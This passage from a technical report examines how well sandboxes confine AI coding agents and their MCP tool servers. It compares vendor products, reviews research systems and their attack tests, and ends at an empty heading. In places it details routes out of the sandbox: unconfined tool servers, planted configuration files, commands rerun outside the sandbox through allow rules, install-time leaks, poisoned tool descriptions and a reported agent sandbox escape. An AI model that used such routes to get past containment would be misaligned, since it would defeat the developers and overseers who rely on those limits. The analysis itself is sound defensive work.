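All of them resist tampering fairly well. A process can tighten its Landlock or seccomp rules but can't loosen them, and it can't edit a Seatbelt policy once the kernel has applied it. A container is easier to weaken, because a process with administrator privileges inside it may be able to change the container itself, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* removes those privileges. In a virtual machine, a process with full control of the guest kernel still doesn't control the hypervisor. All of these mechanisms are vulnerable if the policy is stored in a file that the confined process can write, since the process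 could then relax the rules for its next start.

With some exceptions, processes inside the boundary can't avoid the checks in the kernel or the hypervisor. Landlock, for example, regulates only the kinds of action that its rules declare, and it can't explicitly restrict a few special files. Virtual machines come closest to complete mediation, because a guest can reach the host's files only through the routes the hypervisor offers.

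A more serious gap opens when some of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing is effective only if all relevant effects pass through its checks. Its example is IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a restricted environment if it calls them directly, but not if they come from an MCP server, even though those are the tools that strangers are most likely to have written.

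A shared kernel does worst on size. Bubblewrap has about 4,500 lines of C and Sandlock about 7,000 lines of Rust, which a careful reviewer could read, but these programs mostly set up limits that the enormous Linux kernel enforces. gVisor is also large, since it reimplements much of Linux, but an attacker has to get through two kernels that share no code, one of them written in a language that rules out the most common type of memory error. A microVM's device code is small enough to review thoroughly. The microVM still relies on the real machine's kernel and processor, so it comes closer to meeting Anderson's standard but still falls short.

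### How a boundary fails

A flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor can break the boundary, and this is a greater concern with agents than with most programs because agents are built to run arbitrary code. Prasakis notes that an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and reached the internet in 2026. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in another sandbox's network filter that could let data out, though its discoverers knew of no attacks that used it.

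Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's data from the processor's timing and other side effects, even if the code separating them has no flaws. gVisor's developers acknowledge that gVisor offers little protection against this and that virtual machines have the same problem, so the defence has to come from the host machine's kernel and hardware.

Wrong settings are a more common cause of failure. According to Bubblewrap's documentation, the protection depends entirely on the options passed to it, and anything shared with the sandbox might help an attacker get out. Access to local sockets is the easiest setting to get wrong. For example, a sandboxed server that can reach Docker's control socket effectively has access to the whole machine, because the program at the other end runs with high privileges and carries out the server's requests. Any processes that program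 starts are its own children, not the server's, so they don't inherit the server's limits.

The sandbox may also not be running. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start, for instance because a component is missing. An administrator can turn this into a hard failure. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can confine a tool server as well as the agent, starts with strict default limits if it finds no settings file and refuses to start if the file is invalid.

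Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and Georgia Tech's online groups, and treats the result as an informal signal. These respondents probably know more about sandboxes than most users do, so the share among all users may be lower.

Finally, a boundary that works as designed can still fail to contain a server if a trusted program outside it uses a file the server wrote inside. This is another case of the confused deputy. The developer's editor, terminal and version-control software all have the developer's full rights and read files that can contain commands. If the sandbox lets a server write anywhere in the project, the server could leave such a file there, and one of these programs might later run the commands in it.

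Agent software is one of these outside programs. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with access to certain configuration files could add tool servers or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. Its sandbox runtime blocks writes to several of these files by default. On macOS, the block also covers new folders, because Seatbelt checks each write as it happens. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so the block doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. Anthropic advises users to deny writes to the remaining configuration paths and to review whatever an unattended session could change.

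A stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine, doesn't solve this problem. If the developer shares the project folder with the virtual machine and allows writing, hostile code inside can plant the same file as it could from a process sandbox. Allowing writes to as little as possible is safer. The documentation agent's filesystem server can change only a README, which programs normally don't run. When a task needs wider access, Sandlock can keep all changes in a separate copy until the user accepts or discards them. The user may then catch a planted file, but only if they read the changes.

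## Which parts of today's coding agents run inside such a boundary?

A sandbox confines only the processes that start inside it. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all include one, but it mainly covers the shell commands that the model requests. Local tool servers usually start outside it, so a developer who reads that an agent is sandboxed may wrongly assume that the fetch server can't open the SSH key.

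### Claude Code

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Once the user turns it on, it confines the commands the model runs through the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and every process those commands start. It doesn't work on native Windows, where commands run unconfined.

Suppose the developer turns the sandbox on, adds a rule that blocks reading the folder with the SSH key, and asks the agent to run the project's test suite. If hostile code in the tests tries to open the key, the kernel blocks it. But the fetch server can still open the key in the same session, under the same settings. Because the server is not a shell command, Claude Code starts it outside the sandbox with the developer's full access.

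Command hooks, language servers (programs that analyse source code for an editor) and several small helper commands also run outside the boundary with full access. This is fairly reasonable for hooks, because the user normally writes them and they are part of the checking, but not for a tool server from a public registry.

Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run inside its own process, where they are subject to permission rules but not to the sandbox. A sandbox rule that blocks reading a folder therefore has no effect on the Read tool. A permission rule that denies reading the folder applies both to the Read tool and inside the sandbox, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's configuration. Neither rule restricts a local tool server. Running outside the sandbox matters less for the built-in tools because, as Anthropic points out, they don't start arbitrary code, so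 their arguments describe what they will do.

Even shell commands can leave the sandbox. When one fails inside it, the model may ask to rerun it outside. In Manual mode the user decides, and in auto mode the classifier does. But if the command matches an allow rule, Claude Code runs it outside without asking, so a rule the user wrote to avoid prompts can also let commands leave the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries. They can also list commands that should always run outside, such as Docker commands that don't work in the sandbox, but the model may be able to edit the files those commands act on.

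By October 2026, Anthropic still had Claude Code run commands unconfined if the sandbox couldn't start, unless a setting forbade it.

Anthropic has clearly considered tool servers as a way out of the sandbox. Confined commands can't write to the files in which a project lists its servers, so they can't add new unconfined ones. This doesn't restrict the unconfined servers that the user has installed.

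### Codex

OpenAI describes two separate controls for Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop for the user's approval. A user who sets the approval policy to "never" gets no prompts, but the operating system still enforces the sandbox. A different setting, which OpenAI labels dangerous, removes the sandbox.

Codex's sandbox is on in the default permissions mode, according to a May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sandbox*. By default, commands can't use the network and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. OpenAI states that Codex runs both shell and file tools inside the sandbox, so it covers more than Claude Code's does.

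Establishing where local tool servers run requires combining sources. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, from May 2026, describes a stdio server as a local process that Codex starts from a command. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July 2026, permission profiles, a newer way of setting the sandbox's limits, govern the commands that Codex runs on the user's machine, while MCP servers "use their own controls".

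OpenAI's listed controls for a local stdio server include its working folder, the environment variables it receives, which of its tools the model may use, and whether Codex asks for approval before a tool call. Withholding environment variables keeps some secrets from the server, but none of these settings limits which files it can open or which addresses it can contact. The controls on tools and approvals are middleware enforcement, which a hostile server can ignore. A local server therefore almost certainly runs with the user's ordinary rights, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

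An experimental setting starts a stdio server in a remote environment instead, which would keep the server away from the developer's files unless someone copies them there.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about commands that the sandbox can't handle. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits. But this refusal also applies only to commands, so it doesn't stop a tool server that runs outside the sandbox.

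### Zed, Cursor and Gemini CLI

Zed is a code editor with its own agent. Its documentation from August 2026 lists only two sandboxed tools, one that runs terminal commands and one that fetches web pages. Terminal commands can read most of the disk, but they can write only to the project and a temporary location, and they can't use the network without approval. The agent's other tools have to satisfy Zed's permission settings but don't run in the sandbox. The documentation doesn't list MCP servers as either sandboxed or excluded.

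Zed may enforce the limit on its fetch tool in its own code rather than through the operating system. On Linux, terminal sandboxing needs bubblewrap, but the fetch tool needs no extra software on any platform, which suggests that Zed checks the address itself before fetching the page. For a built-in tool that isn't malicious, this check should work about as well as OS-level enforcement.

Zed's sandbox also doesn't cover its language servers, extensions, ordinary terminal tabs or external agents, such as another company's agent running within the editor. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Zed may run a command unconfined and display a warning, much as Claude Code does.

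The best evidence on Cursor is an outside comparison, *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group that covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they stood in May 2026. Plaskett found that Cursor's desktop application sandboxed its agent by default on macOS. The agent could write files and run programs in the project without asking the user, but had to ask before reaching other files or unfamiliar websites. Cursor's separate command-line agent offered similar sandbox modes and a mode with no sandbox.

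Cursor's desktop application builds on Visual Studio Code and inherits some of its security design. But the two editors come with different agents, so Cursor's default is not evidence of what Visual Studio Code's agent confines.

Plaskett left MCP servers out of the comparison because their risks "are already well known", so it provides no independent check of where each product runs them. Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, reports a finding by the security company Adversa AI that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub Copilot CLI start MCP servers as unsandboxed processes with the developer's full privileges. This report is second-hand, but for Claude Code it agrees with Anthropic's documentation. Codex's absence from Adversa's list doesn't show that Codex confines its servers, since Adversa mainly examined how a project's files can get a server started.

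The table compares sandboxes on the user's own machine, with the date of the documentation or, for Cursor, of Plaskett's review.

| Product and date | What the boundary confines | On by default? | Local tool servers | Hooks | File tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox (October 2026) | Shell commands and their child processes | No | Outside, with the user's full access | Outside, with the user's full access | Outside, under permission rules |
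| Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine (November 2026) | The whole Claude Code process | No | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Codex (May to July 2026) | Shell commands and file tools | Yes | Almost certainly outside | Typically outside, according to Plaskett | Inside |
| Zed (August 2026) | Terminal commands, and the addresses that the fetch tool can contact | Apparently yes | Not among the sandboxed tools | Not stated | Outside, under permission settings |
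| Cursor's desktop application on macOS (May 2026) | The agent's commands | Yes | Not examined | Typically outside, according to Plaskett | Not stated |

These entries could go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed several details of its sandbox within a few months in 2026, and OpenAI labels its permission profiles a beta feature.

### What the outside comparison adds

Plaskett also shows that agents from the same company can differ in what they confine. Anthropic's desktop application contains a general-purpose agent called Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine, and a coding agent that Plaskett understands to be built from the same code as the command-line version. A user who switches from the Cowork tab to the coding tab therefore no longer has the protection of the virtual machine.

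New features can also run outside a sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic had just announced dynamic workflows, in which the model writes JavaScript that Claude Code runs. Plaskett found that these scripts did not run in an operating-system sandbox. The user was supposed to catch a harmful script in an approval dialog, but had to click to see the full code.

Plaskett lists ten past flaws that let an agent act without the required prompt and six that let code out of a sandbox, and vendors have addressed them. Nine of the ten prompt flaws were in Claude Code. These counts depend on where researchers looked, so they do not show that one product is safer than another. Most of the prompt flaws came from the code that decides whether a shell command is harmless enough to run without asking. That code has to interpret the command exactly as the shell will, and small differences can let a harmful command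 through.

According to the white paper, Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent ask users whether they trust a folder before working in it. If code from the folder runs before the user agrees, the vendors treat this as a vulnerability. If the user agrees and the folder's own settings then start a harmful program, the vendors generally treat it as a risk the user accepted. Cursor's desktop application does not ask this by default, so its users may accept that risk by opening a folder.

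### Putting the whole agent inside

Claude Code users can put their local tool servers inside a boundary by running Claude Code itself in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses the same operating-system mechanisms as the built-in sandbox. Any local server that Claude Code launches is then a child process and inherits the runtime's limits. In November 2026, Anthropic still described the runtime as a beta research preview.

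By default, the runtime blocks all network access and nearly all writing, so the user has to allow what Claude Code needs, including access to the project folder, Claude Code's own configuration folder and the address of Anthropic's model service. Every program inside the boundary shares the same permissions, so the fetch server gets all of this access even though it needs none of it. The filesystem server also gets access to the documentation site, which the fetch server needs.

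As with the built-in sandbox, the developer may still have to block reading of the SSH key's folder explicitly.

The runtime can also wrap a single tool server. The developer could then give the fetch server access to one website and no personal files, even if the rest of Claude Code needs more access. But this takes more work, because somebody has to write a policy for each server.

A container or virtual machine can also enclose the whole agent, so that the tool servers can reach only what the developer has put inside. That normally includes the agent's own login details. OpenAI warns that if a developer runs Codex in a container with Codex's sandbox switched off, a malicious project could steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. A hostile tool server in the same container could do the same.

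Claude Code can enforce its built-in sandbox through settings that an administrator controls. This sandbox is the easiest boundary for a company to require, but it leaves tool servers unconfined. Claude Code can't enforce any other boundary by itself, so a company that wants its developers to use a container or a virtual machine needs other software to stop them from running Claude Code outside one.

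A virtual machine around the agent does not always contain the tool servers either. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in small virtual machines. Its MCP gateway connects the agent to tool servers that the user has registered on the real machine. Docker's *MCP gateway*, from November 2026, states that local stdio servers "run on the host, not inside the sandbox", where "host" means the user's computer, not the agent software. For the documentation agent, the language model's commands would run inside a virtual machine, while the fetch server would run on the laptop with the SSH key.

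Some servers on this route run in ordinary Docker containers, which have their own boundary. Others start from a command that the user supplies, and Docker warns that these processes can access files, network resources and credentials on the user's machine. If the developer instead configured the fetch server directly in Claude Code, and Claude Code launched it inside the virtual machine, the server would be confined along with the agent. The same server, used with the same product, can therefore run inside or outside the virtual machine, depending on how the developer connected it.

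### Agents that run in the cloud

A cloud agent runs on the provider's machines, so its commands and local tool servers can't open files on the developer's laptop, such as an SSH key, unless somebody uploads them. The agent still needs the project's code and often some credentials, so it still needs a boundary.

Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, work happens in two phases. In the setup phase, the container can download the software it needs and has access to any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access before the model starts work. Hostile code that the model runs afterwards therefore can't steal those secrets, but hostile code in a package that runs during setup could read them and send them out over the internet.

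Anthropic provides a virtual machine for Claude Code, with a network proxy that allows access to a default list of sites. The whole Claude Code process runs inside the virtual machine, including any local tool servers it starts. A second proxy, outside the virtual machine, holds the user's GitHub token and gives the session more limited credentials.

Remote tool servers are different, because the provider may contact them from somewhere other than the agent's machine. OpenAI lets customers build hosted agents whose commands run in an environment the customer controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, from September 2026, distinguishes "executor" connections to tool servers, which start in the customer's environment and so are subject to the customer's egress controls, from "remote" connections, which start from OpenAI's own service.

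Suppose a company runs the documentation agent this way and allows its environment to contact only the documentation site. A command that tries to upload private code elsewhere will fail. But if the model puts the same code in the arguments of a remote tool call, OpenAI's service delivers it without going through the company's firewall. The company can control such calls only by choosing which remote servers to connect and which calls to allow.

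### Why vendors leave tool servers outside

Vendors introduced these sandboxes largely to reduce the number of approval prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic both let sandboxed commands run without asking, because the operating system limits the damage. Shell commands were the obvious place to start, since they are frequent and their text reveals little about what they will do. The designers were mainly concerned about a model requesting the wrong command, and the sandbox handles that quite well. Users choose to install tool servers, and vendors have mostly treated the code in those servers as the user's responsibility.

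There are also practical reasons, since many tool servers exist to reach things that a tight sandbox blocks. OpenAI's examples of useful servers include ones that control a web browser, read designs from Figma or fetch error logs from Sentry. A browser tool may need to communicate with a program on the user's desktop, and the others may need network access and a login. Astrix's study suggests that most servers need credentials.

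Many of these tool servers would break if Claude Code ran them under the rules it uses for shell commands. Its sandbox sends all network traffic through a proxy, and Anthropic notes that most database drivers ignore the proxy settings. A server that queries a company database would therefore fail to connect, even if the developer had allowed the database's address. The server would work outside the sandbox without extra configuration, which is what most users want when they install it.

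Keeping a server outside the boundary can also protect its credentials from the agent. With Docker's gateway, the login tokens for remote services stay on the user's machine, so a hijacked agent in the virtual machine can make calls through the gateway but can't copy the tokens and use them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle in the company's own use of Codex, where login credentials for MCP servers are kept in the operating system's protected password store.

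This is a good reason to separate the agent from the credentials, but a weak one for leaving the server unconfined. A server can run in its own sandbox, outside the agent's, with access to one token and one service but not the SSH key. The documentation agent's fetch server doesn't even need a token. The practical reasons show that one policy doesn't suit every server. So far, vendors have mostly left users to write the other policies, and users may not know what a server legitimately needs.

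## How well does confining tool servers work in tests?

Bühler and colleagues' system, AgentBound, gives each tool server its own policy. The server's developer declares what kinds of access the server needs, the user narrows these to particular folders and websites, and a container enforces the policy.

### From a manifest to a container

The developer's declaration, called an AgentManifest, contains a short description of the server and a list of capabilities. Here a capability means a general kind of access, such as reading files, whereas in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy it means a reference to one particular resource. The developer chooses from a fixed list that Bühler and colleagues adapted from Android app permissions. It covers files, environment variables, running commands, the network, devices such as the camera, and a few other things such as the clipboard.

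For the documentation agent, the filesystem server's manifest declares that it reads and writes files, and the fetch server's manifest declares outgoing network access. Neither manifest needs to name a folder or a website. The user supplies those when the agent runs, by approving read access to the project, write access to the README, and connections to the documentation site. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the run. So:

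rights(process) ⊆ access declared in the manifest ∩ access granted by the user

A server that contacts only one web service can include the service's address in its manifest, so nobody has to type it. Permissions that change often, such as the folder for each task, need consent every time.

The enforcing component, AgentBox, runs each server in its own Docker container, without any change to the server's code. It shares only the approved folders with the container, passes in only the approved environment variables, and limits the network with a firewall. When the container starts, it takes these steps:

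1. It installs the server's package from npm or PyPI.
2. It looks up the network addresses of the approved websites and adds firewall rules that allow connections to them.
3. It blocks all other traffic.

This order leaves a gap because packages can run code while they install, when the network is still open. Hostile installation code couldn't take the SSH key, which isn't in the container. But it could probably send out the project's files and any access keys in the environment variables, since Docker normally makes both available when it starts a container. Installing the package beforehand, in a container with none of the user's data, would close the gap.

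The firewall has two other weaknesses. It filters by network address rather than website name, so allowing one website can also allow unrelated ones that share its address, as websites at large hosting companies often do. It also runs inside the container, so it only works if the server lacks the administrator rights needed to change the firewall's rules.

AgentBox so far enforces fine-grained limits on only some of its listed capabilities, those covering files, environment variables and the network. A container can have either full access to the camera or none. Bühler and colleagues suggest using a separate trusted program to control access to the clipboard, location and notifications.

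### What popular servers need

Bühler and colleagues studied the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory to find out what access real servers need. They could download and analyse 296, and had language models generate a manifest for each from its code and documentation. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write files.

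The figures for network access and file reading add up to 157.2%, so at least 57% of the servers need both. Stealing a file requires the same combination, but a policy that forbade it would break most popular servers, so the protection has to come from the user's choice of which folders and websites to allow. The share that reads environment variables fits Astrix's finding that most servers need credentials, since developers commonly supply access keys that way.

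These percentages are estimates because they depend on the generated manifests. They also describe the most popular servers, which may need more access than a typical small one.

### How accurate are the generated manifests?

Few developers would write a manifest for a system that nobody uses yet, so Bühler and colleagues automated the first version. gpt-5-mini reads the server's code and writes five drafts, then a stronger model, gpt-5, compares them with the code and merges them into one. The software rejects any draft that includes a capability outside the fixed list or doesn't give a reason for including a capability.

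Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 clear answers. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Of these, 71 did not reply and 4 left the question open. Of the other 21, 17 accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it. Even if the developers who answered were typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 92%. They may not have been typical, since developers who reply may also be more likely to read the manifest carefully, or to accept it out of politeness.

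Comparing the generated manifests with ones the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers gave a higher figure. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 points, or 96.4%. But with 17 points per server, manifests also earned points for leaving out capabilities that a server obviously doesn't need, such as Bluetooth. A typical server needs only three or four capabilities, so an empty manifest would probably have scored around 80%. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched exactly, so about two in five contained at least one mistake.

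According to Bühler and colleagues, most of the mistakes were unnecessary capabilities, and few were missing ones. Unnecessary capabilities are easy to overlook and let a hostile server do more. The user's choices limit the damage, because a manifest that wrongly declares file reading doesn't by itself give the server access to any folder.

The list of capabilities seems adequate. The developers who replied named no access that it didn't cover, and Bühler and colleagues also generated manifests with the full set of Android permissions to check for omissions.

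### The attack tests

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBox on 15 servers. One was their own key-stealing server, which had sent out the SSH key when it ran without a sandbox. Four came from the public dataset accompanying Song and colleagues' work, and ten from a public set of security challenges.

| Server | What it does | Did AgentBox stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key stealer, with no network | Reads the SSH key and tries to send it out | Yes | It read the key but had no way to send it |
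| Key stealer, without access to the key | The same | Yes | It could not open the file |
| Google Maps and weather servers | Contact an attacker's address in place of the usual one | Yes | The firewall blocked the new address |
| Clock server | Uses its description to redirect payments made through a wallet server | No | No process broke its policy |
| WeChat server | Lets an attacker's text act as a database command | No | The server was allowed to use the database |
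| Six challenge servers | Include poisoned descriptions, a rug pull and hostile code | Yes | The harm required files, commands or addresses outside the policy |
| Two challenge servers | Inject instructions into what the model reads | No | The attack targets the model |
| One challenge server | Returns access tokens in an error message | No | The tokens leave in an ordinary reply |
| One challenge server | Combines several attacks | In part | AgentBox blocks only the parts that need forbidden access |

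AgentBox therefore stopped 9 of the 14 servers from the public collections, if the partial success counts. Bühler and colleagues excluded the server with the error message as too artificial, which is debatable because real programs sometimes print secrets in their error messages.

They conclude that AgentBox prevents all the attacks that target the environment, meaning files, the network and other system resources. This is nearly true by definition, because they sort the attacks by whether each one needs access that a sandbox can withhold. The tests are still a useful check that the enforcement works. They also show that attacks with the same name can have different results. AgentBox stopped some poisoned descriptions but not the clock server's, because the payments went through a permitted service.

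All these tests started from a policy that the attacker had not written. For the four servers from the public dataset, Bühler and colleagues used manifests generated from the honest originals, and they wrote the other manifests themselves. They expect developers to distribute manifests with their servers in practice, so a hostile developer would write the policy for a hostile server. That developer could declare that a fetch server reads files and claim that it needs to do so to cache pages. The SSH key would then be safe only if the user refused access to the folder containing it, and people approve most prompts. Generating the manifest with a model doesn't completely avoid this problem, because the model reads the same developer's code and documentation.

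None of the attackers adapted to the defence. The public servers existed before AgentBound, so their developers had no reason to exploit its installation step, share an address with an approved website or attack Docker. Fifteen servers are too few to estimate what share of real attacks AgentBox would stop. The results are good evidence that it blocks straightforward theft when the policy is correct, but they tell us little about how it would perform against a determined attacker.

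### What AgentBox costs in speed

The container makes servers slower to start. Bühler and colleagues timed five servers on a Mac and on a Debian Linux virtual machine, and summarise the delay as roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds. The delays they measured varied slightly more, from 89 milliseconds for the weather server on the Mac to 433 for the key stealer on Debian. The relative increase is greatest for small servers. For example, the Google Maps server took 76 milliseconds to start on Debian without AgentBox and 395 with it.

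Once a server is running, the container adds very little delay. Reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian. The timings exclude downloading and installing packages, so the first start would take longer, with or without a container.

Compatibility could be a better objection to confining tool servers than speed. The timing test shows that basic operations work inside the container, but not how many of the 296 popular servers would work normally under their generated manifests.

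### Sandboxing honest servers with flaws

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sandbox stops an attack and whether the server still works inside it. They studied honest servers whose flaws let an attacker choose which file a tool opens. In Anthropic's Git server, for example, a tool for adding files to a code repository accepted a file from outside the repository, and another tool could then display its contents. The host had approved both calls, and neither tool was supposed to give access to the user's other files.

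Their system, MCP-FSD, works out what each tool should be able to reach. A language model drafts a policy from the tool's description, its arguments and the way the server starts. The system then widens the draft to cover anything the code needs to run, such as libraries. For the Git server, this gives write access to the repository and read access to the libraries. MCP-FSD places a file with fake credentials outside these limits and runs three tests:

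- The attack, without a sandbox, has to return the fake credentials.
- A normal request, inside the sandbox, has to succeed.
- The same attack, inside the sandbox, has to fail to return the credentials.

Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 flaws in this way, but they counted a flaw only if it passed all three tests. Any case in which a sandbox broke the server or failed to stop the attack would have been left out, so the figure can't be used to calculate a success rate. The result does show that a policy can often be narrow enough to stop attacks on a real flaw and wide enough for normal use, and that software can find such a policy.

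The normal request was a fairly easy test, since it shows only that one operation works, not that a user could rely on the server all day. A failed attack could also have more than one explanation. Some replies included the operating system's refusal, but others only lacked the credentials, which doesn't identify what the sandbox blocked.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the server's code was honest, so their tests replayed a request that exploits a particular mistake. A malicious server could attack in many other ways. The file limits would apply to it equally, but the tests don't cover its network connections.

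They also searched for servers with unexpected access to files. Of 4,806 servers they could start and classify, 787 (16.4%) could use files in some way although their main purpose was something else. This is only a reason to look more closely, because a server that stores notes for an agent, for instance, has to write them somewhere. The more concrete outcome was 13 published security advisories, including two numbered vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git server.

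### A policy for each call

AgentBox and MCP-FSD confine a server process as a whole, but what a server should be allowed to do can change from one call to the next. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Publishing is harmless if the file contains only debugging options, but not if it contains a secret key. A fixed rule on connections to GitHub either allows publishing in both cases or blocks it in both.

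Their prototype, developed at Brown University, puts small sandboxes inside the tool's own code. For a tool that writes files, it works like this:

1. A program analyses the tool's source code and lists its effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. Adam and colleagues call the list a synopsis.
2. The tool's developer replaces each direct file write with a wrapped version, which checks the path against a policy before it writes anything.
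3. The program analyses the code again, to confirm that no unwrapped effects remain and that the tool can't alter the policy it receives.
4. When the model requests a call, the host compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It either refuses the call or sends it with limits for that call alone, such as permission to write only to the README.

The analysis alone would be too strict. It can show that a tool writes files, but usually not which ones, because the path isn't known until the tool is called. The wrapped version receives the path with the call and can check it.

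Adam and colleagues compared their prototype with three alternatives in three scenarios, each with an intended version that the system should allow and a harmful version that it should block. One was the GitHub example. In another, a developer asked the agent to save a key in a project file and add instructions to a terminal start-up file. In the harmful version, the agent guessed the wrong folder. The third scenario involved private source code and a tool that secretly sent usage statistics to an outside address.

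| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with sandboxes inside the tool | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox was Anthropic's sandbox runtime with a fixed policy. It blocked the intended change to the start-up file because such changes are usually dangerous, but it let the agent publish the secret key.

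The comparison is a little unfair to the single sandbox. It also let the tool send out its secret statistics, but a policy that allowed only the websites the developer needed would have blocked that, as AgentBox blocked the fake Google Maps server. The GitHub example is more convincing because both versions contact the same website for the same purpose, so a fixed list of allowed websites can't block one without blocking the other.

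The prototype's perfect score also depended on the assumption by Adam and colleagues that an "oracle" would supply the right policy before every call. They also made the agent aware of whether the settings file contained a secret. To make the comparison consistent, they replayed recorded sessions, so the agent could not try another route after a refusal. The experiment used one server and three scenarios that the researchers designed themselves. It shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

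It also requires more work from tool developers than AgentBound does, because they have to change their code. The prototype analyses only Rust, whose strict rules make this kind of analysis easier. However, Bühler and colleagues cite a finding that 93.3% of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python. Adam and colleagues expect analysis of those languages to be harder and to reject more legitimate calls.

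Most of the wrapped checks run inside the server's process, not in the kernel, so if the analysis misses a way for the code to open a file, nothing beneath the wrapper blocks it. Adam and colleagues mainly aim to protect users from a negligent or confused developer, and the method looks promising for that purpose. A container around the process would be a sensible addition against a deliberately hostile local server.

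The method could in principle also apply to a remote server, which the user's operating system can't confine. The server would have to prove that it is running the same code the program analysed. Special security hardware can provide such proof, and Adam and colleagues consider it necessary for a complete system.

### WebAssembly and lighter sandboxes

A tool can also run as WebAssembly, a portable program format. The software that runs the tool gives it access only to the files and environment variables the user has listed. IronClaw's restricted environment for directly called tools works this way, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

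Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, built a system called SandScope that can test tools in WebAssembly before a user adopts them. It places recognisable fake secrets in files and environment variables, calls the tool, and checks whether any of these secrets appear in the text the model would read. Few existing servers can run in WebAssembly without adaptation, so SandScope can also start an unmodified server as an ordinary process. Tan and colleagues warn that this gives less protection and advise running such a server in Docker or bubblewrap.

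SandScope completed a basic scan for 35 of 100 repositories. In a more targeted test of those 35, 33 worked again, and in 12 some planted text reached the model. The planted text included the arguments of the tool calls, which many legitimate tools repeat in their replies, so these 12 servers did not necessarily leak secrets. As the low completion rate suggests, automated tests favour servers that start easily, without an account or special configuration, and those may also be the easiest to confine.

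Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock partly for tool plugins of unknown origin. It can divide a task into stages with different limits, so one stage can read private data without network access and another can use the network but receive only what the first passes on. The kernel enforces this separation regardless of the model's output. But the preliminary evaluation they summarise measures speed, so it doesn't show how Sandlock would perform against the servers that Bühler and colleagues used.

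### Detecting what a sandbox allows

A sandbox can't block some of the attacks in the tests above, such as the clock server's. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether operating system records would at least help detect attacks afterwards. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions in Docker containers. For some sessions, they modified 31 real MCP servers to imitate a compromised package. In others, the attack came from a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user's request.

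The researchers recorded each session's system calls and, separately, the information available to the agent software, including the tool descriptions and the conversation. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to identify the malicious sessions. System calls alone were useful evidence, but combining both records generally worked better than using either one. Some kinds of attack were hard to detect from one record but easy to detect from the other. This matches the results for AgentBox, which stopped hostile code but not instructions that misdirected the model.

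Detection is less certain than a sandbox rule, however. Many of the detectors received only numerical summaries, such as how many files a session opened, not the files' names. By these measures, the median malicious session looked much like the median harmless one, and the clearest differences were in the more extreme sessions. A server that reads one small file might not stand out, whereas a sandbox that excludes the SSH key blocks even a single attempt to read it. King and colleagues also examined only completed sessions. The user could learn that a stolen key needed replacing, but the attacker would already have a copy.

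## What harm can a confined tool server still do?

A sandbox has to leave a tool server enough access to do its job:

access the job needs ⊆ rights(process)

However carefully the developer writes the policy, a malicious server can still do harm using only the access it allows, which is called authorised misuse. The kernel can check whether a connection goes to a permitted address or a write goes to a permitted file, but not whether either serves the user. Bühler and colleagues call this limit the semantic gap, and it is why their sandbox could not stop the clock server from redirecting payments.

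The chief executive of Permit.io predicts in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* that most damaging incidents will involve misuse of valid credentials, not break-ins on the machine. Permit.io sells authorisation software and the article gives no counts, so this is only an opinion. It is plausible, though, because more tools now change things outside the agent. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 tools in which the share that do so rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A sandbox has to allow such changes for the tools to work, which leaves more room for misuse.

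### Misuse within a good policy

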